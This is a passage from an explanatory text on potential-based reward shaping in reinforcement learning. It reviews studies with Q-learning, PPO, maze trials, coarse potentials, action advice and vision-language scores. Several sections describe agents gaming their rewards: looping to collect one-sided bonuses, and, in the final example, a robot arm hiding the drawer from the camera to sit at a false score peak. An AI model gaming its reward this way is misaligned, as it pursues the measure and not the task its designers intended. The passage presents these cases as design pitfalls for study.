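They tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker that learned by Q-learning, with about 30 actions per episode. One version got a shaping reward after every action. In two others, the program saved up the rewards and paid out their average after every 5 or 15 actions. The table shows how many episodes the walker needed before it first averaged 11 metres:

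| Shaping reward | Episodes |
|---|---|
| after every action | 1,400 |
| after every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| after every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| none | 7,000 |

The three shaped versions used the same measurements, so the differences between them come from the timing and averaging of the reward. The figures, averaged over ten experiments, support the claim that feedback helps more when it comes sooner, but do not show that potential-based rewards have a special advantage.

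### Ruling out parts of the world

A good estimate of V can also let a learner avoid exploring states that could not be worth visiting. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind. The designer supplies an estimated value for each state and a factor β such that the true value never exceeds β times the estimate.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork where the best route has a value of 0.8. The designer's estimate for the first room on the left is 0.4, and β is 1.5. The true value of that room is then at most 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so going left is a mistake. The robot can ignore that room and any others reachable only through it, however many there are. If β were 2.5, the limit would be 1.0 and the robot would have to explore the room.

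The algorithm is not given the best route's value of 0.8. It starts with optimistic estimates, lowers them as it gathers experience, and caps each state's estimate at β times the designer's value. It also scales its bonus for trying unfamiliar actions by the designer's value. If an action falls short by a margin Δ, the algorithm tries it at most on the order of (β × largest estimate/Δ)² times.

The theorem bounds regret, the total amount by which the learner's policies fall short of the best one during training. After T episodes, the main part of the bound grows with the square root of T times the number of states that the estimates could not rule out. Without the estimates, the bound uses the number of all states instead. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length, no discounting, a known reward function and rewards between 0 and 1. Each state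 must also be reachable at only one time step.

Gupta and colleagues made the value estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors, then tested them in simulated mazes. The estimates helped the learner much more in a maze with a long useless branch than in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Moderate errors in the estimates made little difference, but large ones slowed learning, especially in mazes with only a few routes to the goal.

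The theorem shows how much a rough estimate of V helps a learner that uses it well. It does not show that a potential-based bonus would speed up Q-learning or PPO to the same extent, because the algorithm never adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward and instead uses the designer's estimates to limit its own.

### Learners with neural networks

PPO is an actor-critic method. It has two networks, an actor that chooses the actions and a critic that estimates values. After each step, the program compares the result with the critic's estimate:

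δ = R + γV(s') − V(s)

Here V is the critic's current estimate. If δ is positive, the step went better than expected and the program makes the action more likely. PPO judges each action by adding up several of these errors.

Now give the robot a shaping reward and a critic whose estimates are lower by Φ. The error becomes

R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = R + γV(s') − V(s)

which is the same δ. This is the actor-critic version of Wiewiora's result. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that it holds exactly only if terminal states have a potential of zero, if the program bootstraps correctly at time limits and if it does not rescale the rewards. A critic that has fully learned Φ cancels the shaping reward, so the bonus can help the actor only until then.

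In practice, the equivalence is only approximate. A network's first estimates are usually small random numbers rather than values a designer has chosen, and each correction for one state also changes the estimates for others. The critic may be unable to learn Φ if the robot cannot sense its position. Programs also often divide the rewards by a running measure of how widely the returns vary, so if shaping makes the returns vary four times as widely, the task reward counts for a quarter as much in each correction.

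Jeon, Heim and colleagues gave the method a harder test in 2023, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed, using PPO with 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel. They also wanted it to keep its body upright, at a height of about 0.6 metres and with its legs roughly symmetrical. One version got a level reward for each of these, another got the same three quantities as potentials, and a third got neither. Each version had ten training runs.

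The robots with potentials reached a slightly higher task return, but only marginally sooner. Their final returns also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the level rewards and 2.03 without shaping. The methods differed more when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its original value. The potentials gave similar results throughout that range. When the level rewards were large, the robot gave up running performance to earn them, particularly the reward for staying upright, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

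These potentials were not strictly neutral. Jeon and colleagues found that training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping formula, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the rest of the learner. By the formula for the missing discount factor, this leaves a level reward of 1% of the potential. The three potentials add up to at most 6, so this reward is at most 0.06 per step, while the robot could earn up to 15 per step for running at the right speed and turning rate. The extra reward probably had little effect on what the robot learned.

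### A pre-registered trial in small mazes

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared different potentials and kept everything else the same. They published the conditions, measurements and main statistical tests before the runs, a practice called pre-registration, which prevents researchers from choosing the most favourable test afterwards. They did 160 training runs, ten for each combination of task, view and reward.

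Both tasks use a 9-by-9 grid, with the start and the goal near opposite corners. Between them is a barrier with a single opening, which is a wall in SimpleCrossing and a line of lava in LavaCrossing. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward. The barrier and its opening move every episode. An agent that reaches the goal gets a task reward of 1 minus a small deduction for the time taken. All agents used PPO with published settings for these tasks and trained for 3 million steps.

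The main measurement was the success rate averaged over the whole of training, so an agent that learned sooner scored higher:

| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall, 7 × 7 squares | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| wall, 5 × 5 squares | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | not tested |
| lava, 7 × 7 squares | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
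| lava, 5 × 5 squares | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | not tested |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly helped. It beat the straight-line potential by 0.39 with the larger view and 0.34 with the smaller one, and both differences were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Its advantage over no shaping was clearly significant with the smaller view (p = 0.007) but only just significant with the larger one (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential was no better than no shaping in any of the four rows, and it was significantly worse on the wall task with the smaller view.

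The shortest-path potential helped because it guided the agent through the opening in the lava line. Without shaping, the agent soon rarely died, and its main problem was finding that opening. In 88% of the episodes that timed out, it had never crossed the line. With the shortest-path potential, only 6% of all episodes timed out before the crossing, compared with 23% with the straight-line potential. On the wall task with the larger view, agents without shaping already succeeded nearly every time, so shaping could improve their results only slightly.

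The one-sided bonus used the same straight-line distance but failed in all 20 runs. In almost every episode, the agents went round in loops and collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses before time ran out. A round trip between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round at each end, and earns at most 0.118. Repeating that for 324 steps would earn only about 6.4, so the agents must have found longer loops on which they spent fewer actions turning.

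Khabibullaev and Dandekar also expected shaping to help more with a smaller view, because the agent then has less information of its own. They tested this by counting the steps from the opening to the goal and found no clear effect.

### Early deaths in lava

The potentials in the trial were negative outside terminal states, so an agent that steps into lava gets a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s). Halfway to the goal, this reward is 0.5 for both potentials. The best step towards the goal earns about 0.12 with the straight-line potential and 0.09 with the shortest-path potential. As with the pit behind cell 10, dying is still never the best policy, but an agent that has not yet learned this may choose the larger immediate reward.

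Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training, and it did. The next table shows the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps:

| View | No shaping | Shortest-path potential | Straight-line potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 squares | 22.5% | 28.9% | 53.3% |
| 5 × 5 squares | 18.7% | 43.0% | 58.2% |

The reward for dying is about equally large under the two potentials, so it cannot explain why the straight-line potential caused more deaths. A likely reason is that the straight-line potential also draws the agent up to the lava where there is no opening. With the one-sided bonus, only 7.7% of early episodes ended in lava, but those agents did not reach the goal either.

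In a further set of runs, Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the straight-line potential by 0.118 in squares next to lava to make the lava less attractive. The share of early deaths was 56.3%, and learning was no faster. The change failed because the agent loses about 0.118 when it approaches the lava but gets the same amount back when it steps in, since the final reward is −Φ(s) and Φ(s) is now lower. The lower potential also penalizes the opening, which has lava on both sides.

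In a simulation, these deaths only waste time. For a real robot near a staircase, they could be expensive, and policy invariance does not prevent them. One remedy is to add 1 to the potential in every non-terminal state. The potential next to the lava is then positive, so stepping in brings a penalty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such a shift, but only on the wall task and for a different reason.

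### Runs that never learned

On the wall task with the smaller view, the shortest-path potential made the result less reliable, even though it measures distance correctly. Three of the ten agents trained with it never learned, and went round in loops until time ran out in almost every episode. The other seven reached success rates of at least 94%, and the ten agents without shaping averaged at least 94%.

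The bonus for standing still that comes with a negative potential looked at first like the cause. In the three failed runs, episodes that timed out collected an undiscounted total of 2.5 to 2.8, while episodes that reached the goal collected about 2.1. A learner that discounted too little could mistake the loop for the better policy.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this explanation by adding 1 to the potential, which turns the small bonus per step into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned. Across all ten, 47% of test episodes contained a loop, compared with 41% for the original potential, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. The average success rate over training was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the original and 0.94 without shaping, so the bonus for standing still cannot be the whole explanation.

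The shift also lowers the shaping reward for the last step by 1, so an agent that enters the goal from the neighbouring square now gets a shaping reward of −0.92. After a 20-step route, its task reward is about 0.94, so its immediate reward for reaching the goal is only about 0.03. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten agents with the shifted potential were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of episodes, compared with three with the original.

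The cause of the loops is unknown. One possibility is that an agent with a view of 5 by 5 squares and no memory cannot work out its distance from the goal, so its critic cannot learn V − Φ. Rescaling the rewards may also cause the loops, but the trial tested neither explanation.

### How far the results carry

The trial is reported in a preprint and covers two small mazes and one learning algorithm with fixed settings. Ten runs per condition are few when the results vary this much. On the lava task with the larger view, the standard deviation between runs without shaping was 0.32, more than the shortest-path potential's average advantage. The shift experiment was not part of the original plan. The failure of the one-sided bonus is the firmest result, because it occurred in every run and the arithmetic of loops predicts it. The shortest-path potential's advantage on the lava task is also fairly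 secure, since it appeared with both views.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a similar result for distance from a 2024 study by Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt. PPO agents in mazes did better with a reward based on the shortest path than with one based on simple distance, though the study did not use the exact potential-based formula. In the mountain car problem, however, the displacement potential in *BAMDP Shaping* was neutral but didn't help.

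The two most direct tests of constant shifts gave different results. Müller and Kudenko found that the right shift could determine whether an agent learned, while shifts made little difference in the MiniGrid trial. The learning methods may explain this. Q-learning and DQN take the action with the highest estimate, so their behavior depends heavily on whether the first update puts an action's estimate above or below those of untried actions. PPO compares each result with the critic's estimate, so the constant cancels out once the critic has learned it.

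*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own value estimates as the potential, rather than deriving it from a map. These estimates should come closer to the ideal potential as training goes on. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the method helped learning in some environments and made it worse in others.

Some of the benefit in the MiniGrid trial may also have come from information about the map rather than from shaping itself. The shaping reward gave the agent information about the complete layout, which the agent could not see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test how much of the gain comes from this information alone, which they could have done by giving the same distance directly to the critic during training, with no shaping reward.

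## Where potentials come from

The shortest-path potential in the MiniGrid trial came from a complete map of each maze. Few designers have such a map, and those who do could often calculate the route without any learning. More often, a designer has only a rough idea of the distance, a simplified model of the problem, an opinion about which actions are good, or a sentence describing the goal. A designer can turn any of these into a potential, but the less they know at the start, the more the program has to learn before the potential is useful.

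### Distance, speed and subgoals

Since the ideal potential is V, a designer choosing a potential by hand tries to estimate how much return is left. For their grid world, Ng and colleagues divided the distance d by the agent's average speed and used the negative of the result, −d/0.8.

That formula suits a task with a cost per step and no discounting. In the corridor, where the only reward is 1 at the goal, the estimated number of steps goes into the exponent instead:

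Φ = γ^(d/speed − 1)

Suppose the robot's wheels slip on one move in five, so that it stays where it is. Its speed is then 0.8 cells per step, and with γ = 0.9 the formula gives 0.9^11.5 = 0.298 in cell 10, compared with an exact value of 0.303. A successful step closer earns a small positive shaping reward and a slip earns a small negative one, which is what a robot whose table starts at zero needs. The formula's weak point is the distance d, because a straight-line distance ignores walls, and knowing the speed accurately doesn't correct for that.

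Ng and colleagues' potential for the task with four flags is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5. It depends only on n, the number of flags collected, and t, the estimated length of the task. The 5 − n is the number of unfinished legs, and the 0.5 assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one. In a corridor of 50 cells with a marker every ten cells, a robot moving at random takes 3,825 steps on average to reach the goal but only 165 to reach the first marker. A potential that counts markers would give the robot its first reward at that marker, but would not guide it between markers.

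Parac and colleagues compute potentials from their reward machine, a diagram of the task's stages. A stage's potential is the total number of stages minus the fewest transitions needed to complete the task from there. In a task of fetching coffee and taking it to an office, agents with this shaping reward learned sooner and had slightly higher final returns than agents without it.

But counting transitions in a diagram can fail to reward a subgoal. The diagram in their worked example has four stages: the start, having the coffee, success and failure. It has a direct transition from the start to success, in case the coffee machine and the office are in the same place. The start and the coffee stage are therefore both one transition from success, so both have a potential of 3. With γ = 0.9, picking up the coffee earns 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as a step that leaves the agent in the same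 stage. To reward picking up the coffee, the designer would have to leave transitions that cannot occur in the actual building out of the diagram.

### Values from a coarser problem

A program can also work out the potential by solving an easier version of the task. Grześ and Kudenko (2010), in *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, give the agent two tables. The fine table holds the action values that the agent uses to choose its moves. The coarse table lumps neighbouring states into groups and holds a single value V(z) for each group z, which serves as the potential of every state in the group. When the agent moves from group z to group z' after t steps, or receives a reward r, the program makes the correction

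V(z) ← (1 − α)V(z) + α[r + γᵗV(z')]

The coarse table has fewer entries, so it fills sooner. If the corridor's cells were grouped in pairs, the value of the goal would spread to the far wall in about half as many episodes.

Grześ and Kudenko tested this on a version of the mountain car problem that gives 1 for reaching the top of the right-hand hill and −1 for the left-hand one. The coarse table ignored the penalty. They divided the car's position and velocity into grids of three sizes and added up the rewards over training. The table compares the two learners after the same number of episodes, at the point where plain Sarsa had collected 1,500:

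| Fine grid | States per group | Episodes | Total without shaping | Total with coarse potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 21 | 4 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 40 × 40 | 8 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 100 × 100 | 20 | about 47,000 | 1,500 | about 7,200 |

The advantage grows with the size of the problem, which is encouraging because large problems are where help is needed. But a total of 7,200 over 47,000 episodes averages only 0.15 per episode, while a car that always reached the right-hand hill would average 1.

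The groups can also mislead the agent. In the folded corridor, a group that covered both sides of the wall would give cell 10 the same potential as cell 1. The published algorithm also corrects V(z) just before subtracting it, so the agent loses a different amount on leaving a group than it gained on arriving. This mismatch shrinks as the coarse values settle, but until then the potentials don't cancel exactly. Devlin and Kudenko published their rule about storing potentials two years after the algorithm.

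Grześ and Kudenko's other method is for R-max, an algorithm that builds a model of the world and assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the best possible outcome. To keep its theoretical guarantee, R-max needs a potential that never underestimates the true value of a state. The program gets one from a second model, in which there are no walls and moves never fail. Removing obstacles cannot make the goal harder to reach, so the values in this model are at least as high as the true ones. In the folded corridor, the model would at first treat cell 10 as two steps from the goal. As the robot bumps into the wall, the program updates the model and recalculates the potential.

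### Advice about actions

Some designers know nothing about values but can say what the agent should do. They can use the action-dependent potentials that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed in 2003. In the form called look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

where a' is the action that the agent takes next. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot sets Φ to 1 for moving closer and to 0 for the other two actions. With γ = 0.9, the values in cell 3 are as follows:

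| Action in cell 3 | Q, task reward only | Q' = Q − Φ, with advice | Q' + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving closer | 0.81 | −0.19 | 0.81 |
| staying | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| moving away | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |

A robot that chose its actions by Q' would stay put, the opposite of what the designer advised, because the shaping rewards favor staying. If the robot will move closer on the next step, moving closer now earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while staying now earns 0.9. The robot therefore has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

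Once it does, the advice works by changing which action the robot chooses. At the start, all the learned entries are zero, so moving closer has a total of 1 and the other actions have 0. The robot walks straight to the goal in its first episode, just as it would if its entries for moving closer had started at 1. Wrong advice takes effect just as quickly. If the designer recommends moving away, a robot with a learning rate of 1 that takes no random actions pushes against the far wall forever, because its total for pushing falls by 10% each time but never reaches zero, the total for the untried actions.

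Look-back advice avoids the correction by comparing the present action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action)/γ

The robot receives the potential when it acts and loses that potential divided by γ on the next step. From any point on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(previous state, previous action)/γ, which the robot's current choice can't change, so it can choose actions by Q' directly. After a move closer, another move closer earns 1 − 1/0.9 = −0.11 and staying earns −1.11, so the immediate reward is higher for the advised action by the full 1.

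A drawback is that the reward for a move depends on the move before it, which the robot's state doesn't record. The program also has to subtract the last potential after the episode ends. According to Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, the 2003 paper provided the theory only for look-ahead advice.

Look-ahead advice can also cancel out. Suppose a designer recommends the same action in two neighbouring states by giving it a potential of 1 in each, and there is no discounting. If the agent takes the action in both states, its shaping reward for the first step is 1 − 1 = 0. The designer probably wanted every recommended action to earn a fixed bonus.

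### Turning any bonus into a potential

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed to have a way to give the agent any bonus the designer liked without changing the best policy. Call the bonus B. While the agent learns its task, the program learns a potential Φ(s, a) by the same kind of rule, but from the bonus with its sign reversed:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−B + γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)]

Here β is a learning rate. When the potential has converged, the bracketed term is zero on average, so γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) equals B on average. That expression is also the look-ahead shaping reward, so the agent receives its bonus in potential-based form.

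Suppose the corridor robot walks straight to the goal and the designer wants to give it 0.1 for each step closer. With γ = 0.9, the potentials for moving closer settle at −0.1 in cell 1, −0.19 in cell 2 and −0.271 in cell 3. The step from cell 3 to cell 2 then earns the intended 0.9 × (−0.19) + 0.271 = 0.1.

The potential changes during training, which is allowed as long as every potential after the first cancels when the shaping rewards are added up. Harutyunyan and colleagues did this sum and concluded that shaping lowers the value of an action by its initial potential, Φ₀(s, a). If every potential starts at zero, there is nothing to add back, and the agent can choose its actions in the usual way.

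The test used a grid of 20 by 20 cells, with a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, towards the goal. Agents that received this bonus in its original form got worse over the 100 episodes because they learned to collect it by moving in loops. Agents that received the converted bonus learned faster than agents with no bonus.

The other test was to balance a pole on a cart for up to 10,000 steps, with a bonus of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. The table gives the average number of steps in the last tenth of training:

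| Shaping | Each method's best γ | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| bonus added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| bonus used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| converted bonus | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The converted bonus came first in both columns. Advice can go badly wrong when the designer uses the bonus itself as the potential, as in the third row, which scored 80. With γ = 0.8, a recommended push followed by another recommended push earns 0.08 − 0.1 = −0.02, while a wrong push followed by a recommended one earns 0.08.

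These results are evidence of faster learning, but the pole task is a weak test of whether shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent has to keep the pole up to continue collecting bonuses, so even the direct bonus did well.

There was reason to doubt the claim of invariance, because the converse of Ng and colleagues' theorem rules out a guarantee for the one-sided bonus of 0.1 for each step closer. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found the mistake in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. The shaping rewards from time t onwards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at that time. This equals −Φ₀(s, a) only for the first action of the whole training run. At every later choice, the agent compares actions by Q − Φₜ, and Φₜ differs between actions.

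Once the potential has settled, −Φₜ(s, a) is the discounted total of the bonuses the agent can expect after taking action a. Q − Φₜ is therefore the value of the action under the task reward plus the bonus, so the agent ranks its actions just as if the designer had added the bonus directly. This doesn't explain why the converted bonus caused no loops in the 20-by-20 grid. Perhaps 100 episodes were too few for the potentials to settle.

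Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the fault on a 2 by 2 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. An agent that steps away and back forever collects the bonus on every second step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.09) = 1.10, slightly more than the 1 for entering the goal. Over 50 runs, agents with the converted bonus did not settle on the best policy, and more exploration did not help. Anna Harutyunyan, who invented the method, is also a co-author of this paper.

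A simple repair is to add the current potential Φₜ(s, a) back before comparing actions. With this correction, agents in the small grid learned the best policy despite the bad advice. But when Behboudian and colleagues reversed the advice so that it pointed to the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice.

Suppose the corridor robot moves closer from cell 3 for the first time, with all its estimates and potentials at zero. The shaping reward is 0, so the move's action value stays at 0. The program then learns from the bonus and lowers the potential for that move to −0.1β. The next time the robot is in cell 3, it adds this potential to the action value, and the recommended move looks worse than the two it has never tried. In the long run, adding Φₜ to Q − Φₜ leaves only Q, so the correction removes the bonus entirely. The bonus can affect learning only before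 the potential settles, and during that time its effect can have the wrong sign.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore gave up changing the reward. In their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task reward alone and learns Φ separately from −B, as before. It chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where the weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 in equal steps over C episodes. While ξ is 1, the agent follows the advice and may well go in loops. But the bonuses never enter Q, so the agent has no inflated values to unlearn when ξ reaches 0, unlike a robot whose one-sided bonus fades out.

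PIES found the best policy in the small grid with bad advice, and it learned faster than plain Sarsa with good advice in the 20-by-20 grid and on the pole task. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, the best values were 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tell in advance which value to use. PIES also doesn't guarantee how well the agent performs until it has explored enough to learn Q correctly.

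### The agent's own estimates

A designer with no advice to give can let the agent supply its own potential. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, the potential is based on the agent's current value estimate, V. Suppose the potential is ηV, where η is a fixed weight. Shaping subtracts the potential from every value, so V settles at the true value minus ηV, which equals the true value divided by 1 + η. With η = 1, the corridor robot's final estimates are half the true values, and the ranking of actions is unchanged.

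Until the robot first reaches the goal, all its estimates are zero, so the potential is zero too and the robot wanders as it would without shaping. After that, shaping makes the early corrections larger. With η = 1, the first correction for stepping from cell 2 to cell 1 is twice as large as without shaping. But the corrections still spread back only one cell at a time.

A potential that depends on the learner's latest estimate can also make learning unstable. With a learning rate of 1 and η = 1, the estimate for entering the goal from cell 1 is 1 after the first success. On the second success, the robot receives the task reward of 1 but loses the potential of 1, so the estimate drops to 0. On the third it returns to 1, and it continues to alternate. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate reaches 0.5 on the first success and stays there. Khabibullaev and Dandekar mention mixed results,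 which are not surprising for a method that provides no new information about the goal and adds a potential that changes during learning.

### Scores learned from images

Müller and Kudenko have a vision-language model compare camera images, so the designer has to supply little more than a sentence describing the goal. Their agents control a simulated robot arm in tasks such as opening a window, pressing a button, or operating the appliances in a cluttered kitchen.

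From the model's answers, a neural network learns a score r for each image. It treats the probability of preferring image i to image j as

exp(rᵢ)/(exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

Outside terminal states, the potential is 0.9/(1 + exp(−r)), where r is the image's score. If two images have scores of 1 and 0, the network predicts that the model will pick the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. Their potentials are about 0.66 and 0.45, so with γ = 0.99 a move from the worse image to the better one earns a shaping reward of about 0.20.

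Because training requires many such questions, Müller and Kudenko used models small enough to run on a single graphics card. They tested the models on 100 images from successful attempts at each task, comparing every pair in both orders. The answers were right between 47.7% and 75.3% of the time, depending on the task, while always choosing the first image, or always the second, would score 49.5%. One model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. This bias makes many of the labels useless, but it doesn't favour any particular image, because the pairs are drawn at random during training.

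Even so, the potential was useful. On the button task, where 59.4% of the answers were correct, agents learned faster than with a hand-designed reward that used the exact positions of the gripper and the button. On the door-opening and drawer-opening tasks, the answers were no better than chance, and agents did only slightly better than with the task reward alone. The kitchen tasks had some of the most accurate answers, but learning there was slower and less reliable, so learning depends on more than the accuracy of the answers. Each result comes from five training runs.

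For a cleaner test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program that knew the true distances and gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. On the door task, with 20 runs for each rate, agents learned faster when the answers were more accurate, and the benefit was noticeable once about 60% were correct. When most answers were wrong, agents tended to start out worse than those without shaping. Yet even with every answer wrong, they eventually learned the task and overtook the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that a misleading potential may still make the arm explore more. If so, some of the gain from correct answers may also come from extra movement rather than guidance.

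A learned score is likely to have false peaks, so how the designer uses it matters a great deal. RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method by Wang and colleagues, learns a similar score but rewards the agent for the score's level. When Müller and Kudenko added this reward to the task reward in their comparison, it worked about as well as their own method on the window and microwave tasks, but it prevented agents from learning good policies on three others. They also describe a 2024 method by Lin and colleagues that rewards differences in a score learned from a language model's preferences. This method does not follow the potential-based form, so it can also lead to worse policies.

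Suppose the arm starts in a position with a score of 0 and γ is 0.99. One step away, the gripper hides the drawer from the camera, and the score there is wrongly 0.9. The goal is 100 steps away and also has a score of 0.9, with 0 everywhere in between. The returns depend on how the program uses the score:

| Reward added to the task reward | Staying at the false peak | Going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
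| the score at each step | 90 | 0.70 |
| the plain difference in score | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| potential-based, with 0 at the goal | 0 | 0.37 |

The best policy is to open the drawer under the potential-based reward, but to block the camera when the reward is the score at each step or the plain difference in score.
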